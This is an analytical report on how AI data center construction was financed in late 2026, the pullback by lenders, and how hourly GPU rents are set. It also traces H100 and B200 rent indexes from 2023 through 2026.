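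Only about $70 billion of Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments falls due within twelve months, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). That is still 1.75 times its annualized compute spending in the third quarter, so its payments to suppliers would rise steeply over the next year even if it signed nothing new.

Suppliers have made long-term commitments too. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, mainly because it bought memory several years ahead, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026). These commitments would cover more than a year of production at the $130 billion of quarterly revenue that Nvidia forecast for the end of the year. Nvidia therefore has a strong reason to keep selling if demand weakens, even if it has to offer easier terms. It has begun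 to give its most creditworthy customers between 90 days and a year to pay, Waters reports.

Long contracts delay a slowdown only if customers cannot leave them. A hedge fund told Bloomberg that it had turned down one data center deal because the tenant could leave if the project ran more than three months late, according to Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026). In September Oracle issued a notice of force majeure, a legal claim that events outside its control excuse it from its obligations, so that it could put off payments if a large data center in New Mexico was late. Both terms protect a customer when a building is late, but not when the customer changes its mind. A shortage of power or equipment can therefore let a reluctant customer leave a contract or put off payments, which turns a supply shock into a financing shock. Microsoft's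 late deliveries in the third quarter show that such delays are common enough to matter.

Some agreements are even less binding. Nvidia now describes its largest deal with the neocloud Lambda, worth about $34.9 billion, as "currently terminable by either party", Waters reports. In late 2025, Nvidia had $26 billion in commitments to rent servers from cloud companies and said that some of them might be reduced, ended or sold on to others, according to Liberal.gr, citing The Information.

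Guarantees do little for a project that runs out of money before it is finished. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) examines the contract for the first of the nine Ohio buildings. Nvidia's guarantee takes effect only when the building is complete and ready for service, which Nvidia expects in its fiscal year 2029, beginning at the end of January 2028. Before Nvidia makes its main payment, OpenAI must default, the lease's notice periods must run out, and Nvidia must check the claim. The landlord may also sell the building but keep the right to Nvidia's money, which would leave the new owner and its bank with an empty building and no guarantee. Nvidia said in November that it had paid nothing under any of its guarantees. Its maximum exposure across all of them had reached $118 billion.

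### The lending pullback of October and November 2026

Chip lending was still spreading to new lenders in early October. Chuang and Liu reported in *Banks chase risky chip loans* that Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and other banks were moving into Asian GPU loans, which until then had come mostly from private credit funds.

Within two weeks CoreWeave's bonds had dropped sharply. Investors who bought them in June had accepted a yield, or annual return, of 9.675%. By mid-October their price had fallen so far that a new buyer could earn 15%, according to CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout*. The yield passed 16% in early November, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*, and Waters puts the yield on another CoreWeave bond at about 18% at the end of the month. The cost of insuring the company's debt reached 1,314 basis points on November 25, or $13.14 a year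 for every $100 insured. Under one S&P model, that implies a 68% chance of default within five years. Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of bankruptcy by 2029 at only 28%, Protos reports. The two figures cover different events and periods, and the 68% probably overstates the danger because insurance prices also include a reward for bearing the risk. Lenders still have cause for worry, since CoreWeave's net interest in the third quarter was $846 million and its operating income was $207 million.

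Lenders also became stricter with other borrowers. All of the more than 30 bankers, fund managers and private equity executives Bloomberg interviewed for an October 28 report said that raising money for data centers had become much harder in a few months. Bloomberg counted at least 18 deals with yields of 10% or more, according to Infobae. Ares Management, one of the largest private lenders, stayed out of chip loans because its chief executive did not know how to judge how fast the chips lose value. Banks examined loans more closely, even those guaranteed by companies such as Google and Anthropic, according to SGGP's *Ngân hàng dè dặt với các khoản vay*. Some banks pass part of the risk to insurers. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back* reports that insurers typically take on 20–50% of a loan's risk and keep 50–70% of what the bank expected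 to earn on that part. A bank that pays this much must be keen to reduce its exposure or make room for new loans.

Nebius failed to carry out a planned bond sale in September, SGGP reports, and in October it instead took a short-term loan of $3.5 billion from Citi, due in October 2027. Its chief executive, Arkady Volozh, said that some sources of debt were temporarily unavailable and that the company was relying on advances from customers, according to Asianet Newsable. The loan gives Nebius a year, but the company must repay it on time even if debt markets are still closed.

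Nvidia also reduced its support slightly. Its commitments to neoclouds fell from $36 billion to $32 billion in the quarter to October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. They also apply only if the neoclouds first "secure financing" for the equipment and then get it running, according to Nvidia's results, as quoted by Waters. Waters sees this as a retreat, but investors had feared worse, and shares in Nebius and CoreWeave jumped around 10%. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that future help would go mainly to land, power and buildings, according to Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026). A UBS analyst estimated that a fuller withdrawal could take $50 billion or more out of the market, about 5% of AI capex in 2026. Huang's return in late November may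 not change the policy, because he had begun to question these deals in August.

A U.S. export rule slowed lending to data center companies in Asia. From November 19, companies needed a license to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud, had signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September but had not drawn on it, and its banks could no longer find other lenders to share it, according to The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*. Lenders may cancel a signed but unused loan if the borrower cannot get a license. Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, said some banks had delayed a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian sites serve ByteDance, and one had turned down a $372 million loan for another Malaysian data center. Bankers and analysts told The Business Times that lenders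 were not retreating from Asian data centers, which can still be lucrative with the right borrowers. But analysts at S&P expected lenders in the region to stay more cautious even if Washington reversed the rule.

### The money that was still available

Strong borrowers kept raising record sums. Goldman Sachs counted five AI-related bond issues worth $67 billion between October 29 and early November, UA.News reports. They brought hyperscalers' bond sales for the year to $296 billion, above the $250 billion the bank had forecast for all of 2026. SpaceX raised about $40 billion to buy Nvidia chips, some of it at an interest rate of roughly 7.75%. Even CoreWeave could attract lenders when a contract with a stronger company supported the loan. In late November banks were arranging a $4.5 billion loan to it, secured by chips that Meta has contracted to use, Waters reports.

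Anthropic's share sale was the biggest test of investors' appetite. On November 18 the company sold shares at $83, above its target range of $70–78. The offering raised $81.3 billion, and a private sale raised another $26 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). About $105 billion of the total went to the company, and the rest went to founders who sold shares. The company's portion is one and a half times the $70 billion of commitments due within a year. The shares rose 17% on their first day, then fell back to about $83 before recovering to nearly $92 on November 27.

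The sale was a less independent test than its size suggests. The buyers in the private part included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and all three earn money from Anthropic's growth. Investors were also choosing between labs. OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion in the autumn and had raised about $15 billion by November 12, according to Waters.

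Bank of America expects new AI debt across the whole market to rise by 31% to $685 billion in 2027 and then fall to $531 billion in 2028, roughly the 2026 level.

### How much lenders could lose

According to Flash.gr, Van Nieuwerburgh told The Wall Street Journal that an immediate collapse would cause losses of about $50 billion on data center loans, and that the figure could grow considerably if lending kept expanding. Hepp's stress test, which covers more kinds of debt, estimates losses of $60–140 billion. That is 6–13% of the roughly $1.07 trillion of debt it covers, and a small fraction of the $10–14 trillion that AI shares would lose in the same scenario. Hepp expects the first losses to fall on private credit funds, and through them on pension plans, endowments and insurers, while banks mostly hold safer claims.

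The Bank of England is more worried. Its Financial Policy Committee warned that private credit and complex structures make AI risks hard to identify and could add to losses, SGGP reports. In late November, the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters. The case for small losses depends on lenders knowing where the risk ends up. Social Europe's *After the AI Bubble Bursts* says that commercial banks also lend to private credit firms and accept those firms' loans as security, so a bank can lose money on data centers it never financed.

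In a November working paper, summarized in Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread*, Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su modeled one way losses spread. If one large customer stops paying, several projects with separate lenders lose income together. Removing these links between key companies cut private losses in their model by roughly 30%. They found that owners' stakes are large enough to absorb a good deal of loss on today's debt, but they warn about the next stage of building, in which debt pays for almost 60% of the expansion.

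Chipmakers' guarantees have a similar flaw. Broadcom would have to pay when labs default and used chips flood the market, which is also when its own sales would be falling.

Both loss estimates therefore look reasonable for the debt of 2026 and too low for later years. The $685 billion of new debt that Bank of America expects in 2027 would add almost two thirds to Hepp's total, before repayments. Hepp's stress test also leaves out leases that have not begun, which tenants may try to escape in a slump. But even losses several times larger would probably not set off a rapid banking crisis like that of 2008, because many of these lenders do not depend on short-term borrowing. Hepp expects losses to emerge slowly, through failed refinancings, delayed projects and restructured loans. Lenders still discovering their losses are unlikely to offer generous terms on new data centers, so weaker builders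 could struggle to borrow for years even if no large bank fails.

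## How the rent for an AI chip is set, and why it can rise when investment falls

When lenders turn builders away, fewer new chips reach the rental market, but the chips already installed stay in use. Rents therefore depend on how fast the total stock of chips grows compared with demand. Rents usually move between two levels. The upper level is the break-even rent, which just covers the cost of buying and running a chip. The lower level is the running-cost floor, below which an owner does better to switch a chip off than to rent it out. When rents lie between the two, owners don't recover the full cost of their chips but continue to rent them out.

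### The cost of owning a chip and the cost of running it

The break-even rent spreads a year's costs over the hours that customers pay for:

break-even rent = (yearly capital payment + yearly running cost) / (8,760 × share of hours rented)

Suppose a chip costs $50,000, including its share of the server, network and building. It lasts five years, costs $2,500 a year to run, and customers rent it for 80% of the 8,760 hours in a year, or 7,008 hours. At a 10% cost of capital, the payback formula gives a yearly capital payment of $13,190. With the running cost, the owner has to collect $15,690 a year, or $2.24 per rented hour.

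| What changes | Break-even rent per hour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.24 |
| The owner can sell the chip for $10,000 after five years | $2.01 |
| The cost of capital is 20% | $2.74 |
| The chip lasts three years | $3.23 |
| Customers rent only 50% of the hours | $3.58 |

Idle hours raise the hourly cost more here than doubling the cost of capital does. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a paper on how cloud companies bill for AI, has a similar result from different inputs. Its estimate includes an eight-GPU server at $285,000, another 18% for networking and storage, maintenance, and leased space. Excluding electricity, the cost is $1.90 per GPU-hour when customers use 90% of the hours and $3.40 when they use 50%.

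Simpler formulas can make a chip's owner look more profitable than it is. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), a paper on the cost of AI agents, divides the price of a chip, less its resale value, by the total hours in its life and adds electricity. At $50,000 per chip this gives $1.89 an hour, within 1% of the market rent the paper uses. But the formula leaves out investors' returns and idle time, so the match doesn't prove that owners were covering their costs. Depreciation also leaves out investors' returns. In Lee and Greenbaum's example, a $50,000 chip loses $10,000 of value a year. An owner who charged just enough to cover that and the running costs would ask $1.78 an hour, and would report no loss before interest while the investors earned nothing.

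Running costs are far smaller. The eight-GPU server in *Who Pays for Thinking?* draws 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per GPU. That is nearly twice the 700 watts Epoch AI lists for Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, because a server also has to power processors, memory and fans. If cooling adds a fifth, as Lee and Greenbaum assume, and electricity costs 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, power costs 23 cents per GPU per hour. For Nvidia's new Rubin chip, which they put at 3,000 watts, it costs 54 cents.

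Staff and repairs make up the rest of the $2,500, so the running-cost floor for the $50,000 chip is about 36 cents an hour, a sixth of its break-even rent. Leasing space at $150 per kilowatt per month would add about the same amount. The lease counts toward the floor only if the owner can give up the space or sublet it, since otherwise the owner pays for it whether or not the chip is running.

As rents fall, older chips stop covering their electricity sooner. By Epoch AI's figures, an A100, the H100's predecessor, does a little under a third of an H100's work on 400 watts, so it needs about 1.8 times as much power for the same work. If the two chips' servers have similar overheads and customers pay only for work done, the A100 stops covering its electricity when the H100 rents for around 42 cents an hour.

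### How long chips last

Physical failure rates are uncertain. In a study of its Llama model, Meta found that 9% of chips failed per year, SpaceDaily reports. Without repairs, that would leave 62% working after five years. The software engineer Sean Goedecke cites an academic cluster in which fewer than 20% of the GPUs failed in six years, or under 4% a year, though his source is an online comment. He also cites better evidence. Amazon's cloud chief claimed in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server, and Google claims to run eight-year-old chips of its own design at full use.

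Falling rents are probably a bigger threat to a chip's owner than breakdowns. If a new chip costs the same as the old one, uses the same power and does twice the work, customers with a free choice will pay half as much for an hour on the old one. Owners who expect this need higher rents early on. If the rent for the $50,000 chip falls by 20% a year, the owner must get $3.20 an hour in the first year to break even, and by the fifth year the rent is down to $1.31 an hour.

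In *AI Chip Lifespans* (Princeton CITP, 2025), Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, disputed Nvidia's argument that old chips keep their value because they move from training models to inference (running finished models for users) and then to general computing. Kshirsagar argued that few buyers could absorb so many used chips, because most businesses rent AI rather than run it themselves, and anyone who buys a used chip needs a powered, cooled building to put it in. The likely buyers are therefore mostly the same companies that want to sell. Kshirsagar also cited December 2025 rents of about $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100, and concluded that rents had collapsed to running costs plus a small margin.

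The cost figures do not support that last claim. Even if owners could avoid the cost of leased space as well as electricity and maintenance, they would save only around 80 cents per rented hour for an H100. At $2.10 an H100 earned more than twice that, though probably less than its break-even rent. Rents then rose. In October 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that every GPU model it tracked rented for 9% to 143% more than a steady loss of value over six years would imply, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. As in the spring, though, a shortage could explain the high rents.

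Kshirsagar's point about power is stronger. A data center with no spare electricity can earn more by replacing old chips with ones that do more work per watt. But the owner gains only if the new chips cover their purchase cost and still leave more money per kilowatt than the old ones did. Expensive credit raises that cost, so it tends to lengthen the life of old chips. High rents do too, as the chip research firm SemiAnalysis points out in *The Great GPU Shortage*.

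The period over which a company writes off its chips changes its reported profits and may frighten shareholders, but the break-even rent depends on how long the chips actually earn money. CoreWeave writes off its servers over six years, and Nebius moved from four years to five in January 2026 (Feeley, 2026, *Are the Neoclouds Done?*). The investor Michael Burry estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, while the research firm Alpine Macro called such fears overstated (Fortune, 2025).

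### Why capacity grows after purchases fall

The stock of working chips follows a simple rule:

next year's capacity = (1 − retirement rate) × this year's capacity + new chips

The retirement rate is the share of capacity that wears out or that owners switch off each year. If capacity starts at 100, the retirement rate is 15% and new chips add 80, capacity ends the year at 165, an increase of 65%. If owners cut purchases by 30%, new chips add only 56, but capacity still rises by 41%, to 141. Capacity stops growing only if purchases fall by 81%, to the 15 needed to replace retired chips.

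Recent growth was faster than in this example. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If 15% of the existing capacity was retired that year, new chips must have added 175 units for every 100 in place at the start. If companies then bought 30% less new capacity the next year, total capacity would still grow by about 32%.

While purchases are growing this fast, the retirement rate has little effect on capacity. Chips shipped in the last two years would make up most of the stock even if none ever wore out, according to Epoch AI. The retirement rate becomes important in a slump. If purchases fall from 80 to 15, capacity grows by 10% at a retirement rate of 5% but shrinks by 18% at a rate of 33%.

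The equation measures new chips by the computing work they add, but companies report spending in dollars. If budgets fall by 30% while new chips do 1.5 times as much work per dollar, companies buy 5% more compute than before, and capacity grows by 69%. If chips instead cost 40% more and are no faster, the same cut halves purchases, and capacity grows by 25%. Both things happened in 2026. SemiAnalysis found that server makers had raised prices by more than their own costs had risen, and that some operators delayed or abandoned projects as a result.

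### The price rule

Elasticity measures how strongly customers respond to price. At an elasticity of 1, a 1% rise in rent reduces the amount of compute they want by about 1%. At 0.5, the same rise reduces it by about 0.5%.

Within a year or so, owners cannot add many chips beyond those already on order, and above the running-cost floor they want to rent out all they have. So the rent moves until customers want exactly the capacity that exists. Suppose customers would rent B units at today's rent, capacity is K, and e is the elasticity. If the rent is multiplied by p, customers want B/pᵉ units. Setting this equal to K gives p = (B/K)^(1/e). If demand and capacity start in balance, the rule for the change in rent is:

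price change = (demand growth factor / capacity growth factor)^(1/elasticity)

A growth factor of 1.65 means growth of 65%. Demand growth here means growth in how much customers would rent if the rent stayed the same.

If capacity grows by 41%, demand grows by 65% and the elasticity is 1, the rent rises by 17%. If demand instead grows by only 20%, the rent falls by 15%, or by 28% at an elasticity of 0.5. An imbalance between supply and demand changes the rent more when elasticity is low, because the rent has to change a lot before customers change their plans.

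The best available estimate of elasticity is for tokens, the pieces of text that AI models read and write and providers charge for, rather than for GPU-hours. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach many models, to compare companies that sell the same open model at different prices. A 1% lower price went with about 1.1% more use. Some of that response came from OpenRouter's own software, which sends requests to cheaper providers, and much of it was customers moving from one seller to another. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the market as a whole responds much less in the short run. SemiAnalysis reached the same view from conversations with buyers in spring 2026, arguing that if AI tools return five to ten times their cost, rents can rise a long way before customers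 give up. An elasticity between 0.5 and 1 is therefore a fair guess for a single year, and it is probably higher over several years.

The rule gives implausibly large rent increases when demand is measured in tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models grows about 3.4-fold a year and that token demand grows about tenfold. At an elasticity of 1, rents would nearly triple every year. But token counts exaggerate the growth in demand for chips because each token takes less computing over time, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Working backwards from rents gives a more believable estimate. If rents rise by a third in a year when capacity grows 2.6-fold, demand for compute must have grown about 3.5-fold at an elasticity of 1, or threefold at 0.5.

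### A demand shock, a financing shock and a supply shock

The same fall in capex can go with higher or lower rents, depending on where it starts.

| Case | Demand | Capacity | Rent, elasticity 1 | Rent, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand slows, orders still arrive | +20% | +65% | −27% | −47% |
| Demand slows, purchases fall 30% | +20% | +41% | −15% | −28% |
| Lenders retreat, purchases fall 30% | +65% | +41% | +17% | +37% |
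| Lenders retreat, customers run short of money too | +30% | +41% | −8% | −15% |
| Half the new chips have no power | +65% | +25% | +32% | +74% |

In a demand shock, investment and rents fall together. Rents fall hardest at first because the chips that companies have already ordered keep arriving. A chip that rented for its break-even $2.24 would bring in $1.63, or $1.18 if customers respond weakly to the lower price. Both are far above the 36-cent floor, so owners have no reason to switch chips off, and the surplus lasts until demand catches up or chips wear out. Companies then buy fewer chips because rents are low, which slows the fall in rents but does not reverse it.

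A financing shock can push rents up because customers want as much computing as before, but some builders can't pay for chips. In the example, the rent rises to $2.62. A builder whose cost of capital is 20% needs $2.74, so it still can't return. A hyperscaler that can raise money at 10% needs only $2.24 and earns a comfortable surplus, as does anyone who already owns chips. Rents stop rising when financially strong companies have bought enough chips to make up for the builders who dropped out.

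Higher interest alone raises the break-even rent only a little. According to Feeley, CoreWeave paid 2.25 percentage points over the benchmark rate on a loan in March 2026 and 5.5 points over it on an August loan backed by weaker customers. Even if the whole cost of capital rose by that 3.25-point difference, the break-even rent would go from $2.24 to $2.40. Interest affects the yearly payment on buildings more, because they last longer. Infobae reports that, according to a Morgan Stanley strategist, yields on the best-rated data center bonds rose from under 5% at the start of 2026 to about 7%. That increase adds 18% to the yearly payment on a building that lasts twenty years and 6% to the payment on a five-year chip.

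The outcome also depends on which lenders and investors pull back. If they also fund the customers, as venture funds do for the startups that use Anthropic's models, demand slows too. With chip purchases down 30%, rents fall if demand grows by less than 41%. In the autumn of 2026 the hyperscalers kept buying, so the withdrawal of credit from neoclouds had not visibly made chips scarcer.

A supply shock raises rents more reliably, and it may not reduce spending. If half the new chips arrive before there is power to run them, the buyers have still paid for them. Feeley, citing Berkeley Lab, notes that the median American power project completed in 2025 had taken 61 months to go from connection request to operation. Feeley expects a surplus of chips in 2027 alongside a continuing shortage of power. The resale price of a chip could then fall while the rent for an installed one rises, because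 uninstalled chips can't serve customers.

Delays can also make rents fall later. If the chips that waited for power in the first year start work in the second, on top of a normal year's purchases, capacity grows by 81% and rents fall by 9%, even though demand is still growing by 65%. Lee and Greenbaum warn that when enough projects stall, investors begin to doubt that customers will ever come, so a shortage of transformers can make it harder to raise money.

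Government rules can divide the market. Under American restrictions announced in November 2026, data centers anywhere in the world that already lease a lot of compute to Chinese companies must get a license within 90 days to keep doing so, according to The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs*. If Washington refuses the licenses, Chinese customers will face higher rents elsewhere, while rents for everyone else will fall as the chips the Chinese customers gave up are offered to them.

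### New chips, leaner models and cheaper use

A new generation of chips lowers the rent of older ones by doing the same work at a lower cost. Lee and Greenbaum estimate that a Rubin GPU and its share of the server cost $80,500. Including electricity and a building at their price of $15 million per megawatt, its break-even rent is about $4.30 an hour on the same assumptions as before. If it does four times the work of the $50,000 chip, customers who can get either will pay no more than about $1.08 an hour for the older one. While Rubins are scarce, customers who cannot get them keep renting older chips at higher prices. So the loss of value that owners fear comes when supply catches up with demand, which may be years after the new chip goes on sale.

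Spending can also look weak for a while just before a new chip generation ships, because companies may hold back orders for the outgoing model. Epoch AI found that new capacity had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, with weak signs of a slowdown that it noted might reflect a lull before Rubin.

How much capacity a new chip adds depends on the job. When a model writes an answer, the chip must reread the model's parameters from memory at each step, so memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed. Agents strain memory most because they work through many steps and keep long records of what they have done. According to Epoch AI's November figures, capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold. This may help explain why rents for the H200, which has much more memory than the H100, rose far faster than the H100's in 2026.

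More efficient models can raise or lower the rent. If a software improvement doubles the work each chip does, customers need half as many GPU-hours for the same tasks, but each task also costs half as much, so they do more of them. At an elasticity of 1, the two effects cancel and the rent doesn't change. At 0.5, customers do only about 41% more tasks, so demand for chips falls by about 29%, and the rent has to halve for owners to rent out all their capacity. At 1.5, the rent rises by about 26%. Economists call this case the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal.

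Evidence for the paradox in AI is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 had fallen about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price paid per token hardly changed in 2025 because users moved to better models. Token use grew enormously over the same period. But they interpret their elasticity estimates as evidence against the paradox over short periods, while allowing that it may operate over years as companies learn where AI is useful. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) explains the delay by arguing that cheaper tokens lead companies to redesign their software around agents that use far more of them. Companies then want more tokens at any given price, in addition to using more because the price fell. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not measure the size of this shift.

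If use does respond slowly, models that need less compute could lower rents for a year or two and raise them later. A neocloud whose loan comes due before rents rise could find it harder to repay.

### Where the rule breaks down

Most chips are under contract, so a change in demand affects only those that are not. The price rule, however, treats all chips as if owners offered them to the highest bidder every day. SemiAnalysis divides the market into short rentals of less than three months, contracts of three months to about three years, and deals of four or five years. AI labs dominate the long deals, often taking 24,000 or more of Nvidia's latest chips at a time.

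Suppose long contracts cover 80% of a capacity of 141 units, and the customers who hold them use all of it and resell none. If demand rises to 165, customers without contracts want 52 units, but only 28 are available. At an elasticity of 1, their rent rises by 85%, compared with 17% under the simple rule. If demand is only 120, they want 7 units, and their rent falls by 74%. The average rent across all 141 units still changes by about as much as under the simple rule, up 17% or down 15%, but all of the change comes from the fifth of capacity outside long contracts. In practice, subletting softens these swings. In early 2026, some customers were dividing their clusters and renting out the parts.

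Providers that rent by the hour often keep their listed price fixed for months while the share of hours rented varies. If a neocloud charges $2.24 an hour and that share drops from 80% to 50%, it loses over a third of its revenue without changing its price. SemiAnalysis therefore considers the share of hours rented a better day-to-day sign of demand in this part of the market than the price.

Hoarding also makes the supply on offer smaller than total capacity. During the 2026 shortage, customers refused to give up hourly rentals in case they could not get them back, and labs renewed old H100 clusters that would otherwise have returned to the market. Neoclouds could wait for better offers. If holders keep 10% of the 141 units off the market, the 17% rise in rent becomes 30%. The effect reverses when people expect rents to fall. Customers release the capacity they held in reserve, neoclouds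 hurry to sign contracts, and rents drop by more than the growth in capacity alone would cause.

The price of a GPU-hour depends on what comes with the chip. In September 2026 specialist clouds charged about $2–3.50 for an hour on an H100 and hyperscalers $7–11, according to *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on AI tools for scientists. The higher price buys reliability and connections to a company's other systems, and some customers could not use the cheaper option. Training a large model takes many GPUs that exchange data constantly, so a thousand separate chips cannot replace a thousand networked ones. Also in September, a Chinese company seeking 128 linked H200s specified the networking, storage and round-the-clock support in detail but named no price, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium*. In a slump, single GPUs could become very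 cheap while large clusters stayed hard to rent.

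## What chip rents did from 2023 to the end of 2026

The hourly rent for Nvidia's H100 GPU fell by more than half between late 2023 and late 2025, while companies spent more on chips every year. Rents for nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips then rose through most of 2026, but those for the newest chips fell in October and November. No public exchange records what customers pay, and most large rentals are private deals, so this history comes from a few companies that collect prices in different ways. Their figures for the same chip in the same week can differ by half.

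### How the price indexes work

Ornn, a startup building a market for computing power, bases its rent index only on completed rentals, or "cleared trades rather than scraped list prices", as a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn* puts it. a16z crypto is not a neutral judge of the method, because it led Ornn's $33 million seed round and its parent firm, Andreessen Horowitz, cites Ornn's figures as evidence of strong demand for compute. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, plans to sell futures contracts based on the index, according to Chowdhry's *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (2026).

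Silicon Data, a New York firm, collects on-demand rates, which customers pay by the hour without a commitment. It gathers them from hyperscalers, neoclouds and smaller platforms, then adjusts for networking, cluster size and location (Silicon Data, 2025). Its inputs include marketplace listings, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, so some of its prices are offers that customers may not have accepted.

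SemiAnalysis publishes two price series for the H100. For one-year contracts, it surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and reports the range covering the middle half of their prices. The other is a composite, a weighted average of hourly prices from clouds and marketplaces combined with the survey results. Hyperscalers count for more in the composite than smaller providers, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

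Two newer indexes cover only part of the market. Liquid Compute tracks more than 200 data center companies, many of them in Asia. Platts, best known for oil prices, began publishing daily price estimates for four Nvidia chips in December 2026. The estimates cover capacity that its parent, S&P Global Energy, describes as publicly available in the United States. According to Interfax's *Platts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ*, Platts averages prices from neoclouds and covers only short-term rentals for now.

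EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports two index prices for renting an H100 in mid-October 2026, $2.74 an hour and $3.53 an hour. The lower figure is an average of completed neocloud rentals, with larger deals given more weight. The higher figure is the median of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers, so companies that rented out almost nothing counted as much as large ones. Customers who negotiate pay less than the advertised rate, and big customers negotiate hardest. The 29% gap is therefore mostly a difference between advertised and paid prices, and is little evidence of whether rents were rising or falling.

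The indexes sometimes disagree about direction too. Between January and March 2026, the midpoint of SemiAnalysis's price range for one-year H100 rentals rose by about a third. Ornn's H100 price fell about 23% from its January level over the same quarter, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). SemiAnalysis's range covered customers securing supply for months ahead, while Ornn's price covered short rentals. But SemiAnalysis also found that providers had no short rentals left in February and March, which is hard to reconcile with a low price for them.

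Such gaps make it unsafe to measure a trend using one index for the early prices and another for the later ones. They also explain why CF Benchmarks (2026), which introduced its own H100 index in July, still wrote that the market had no widely accepted reference price.

### The long fall from 2023 to 2025

In 2023 developers wanted far more H100s than Nvidia could deliver. Nvidia's own cloud service charged $36,999 a month for an H100 machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia steps back from DGX Cloud*. With eight chips in a machine, that comes to about $6.30 per GPU-hour. SemiAnalysis has the longest continuous record of what happened next:

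| Period | H100, composite index | H100, one-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | No figure | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

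The composite fell by 57% between late 2023 and October 2025. The one-year contract price fell by 44% from early 2023, using the midpoint of the range. In late 2023 the composite was more than twice the one-year price, because customers who needed chips immediately had to pay much more. By October 2025 it was about 1.7 times the one-year price.

Accounts differ on which providers cut their prices. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle left their rates largely unchanged while new, smaller companies pushed the average down. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon cut H100 and A100 prices by as much as 45%. Both reports may be correct if they describe different months. The composite, which is weighted toward hyperscalers, dropped from $3.34 in the second quarter of 2025 to $2.79 in July, which is consistent with a large cut by one of them.

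None of the three shocks explains this fall. Investment was growing quickly, with capex at the five big American hyperscalers rising from about $226 billion in 2024 to about $381 billion in 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter's data. Rents were high in 2023 because of a supply shock, and they fell as Nvidia caught up and the stock of chips grew faster than demand. If capacity grew about 2.5-fold a year, a 57% fall over two years implies that demand grew between 1.6-fold and twofold a year, depending on how strongly customers responded to the price. This estimate is rough and probably too low, because the H100 also lost value when Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, began to do the same work at a lower cost.

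By October 2025 a typical one-year contract paid $1.70 an hour, below the $2.24 break-even rent for the $50,000 chip in the earlier example. So rents can stay below the cost of ownership for many months without stopping investment, as long as builders expect newer chips or longer contracts to pay better.

### The rise of 2026

The middle of SemiAnalysis's range for one-year H100 rents rose almost 40%, from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. In the autumn of 2025, most people in the industry had expected Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, to push H100 rents down further. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier, and some extended them to 2028. Customers competed to rent interruptible B200s at Amazon for $14 per GPU-hour. By March, customers had booked all the capacity that providers expected to switch on before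 August or September.

SemiAnalysis's composite stayed between $2.80 and $2.83 from November to March. By February SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out, so a customer could see a price of $2.83 and find nothing to rent. Providers seldom change their posted prices, so in a shortage, indexes that rely on those prices can miss a rise that contract customers are already paying.

Ornn's index shows the rise starting later and going much further. According to Tunguz, the B200 went from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April, and the price gap between it and the H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80. Tunguz notes that every major model release since September 2025 came just before or during a jump in B200 prices. New models probably bring in customers, but AI companies release major models so often that almost any price jump will come close to a release.

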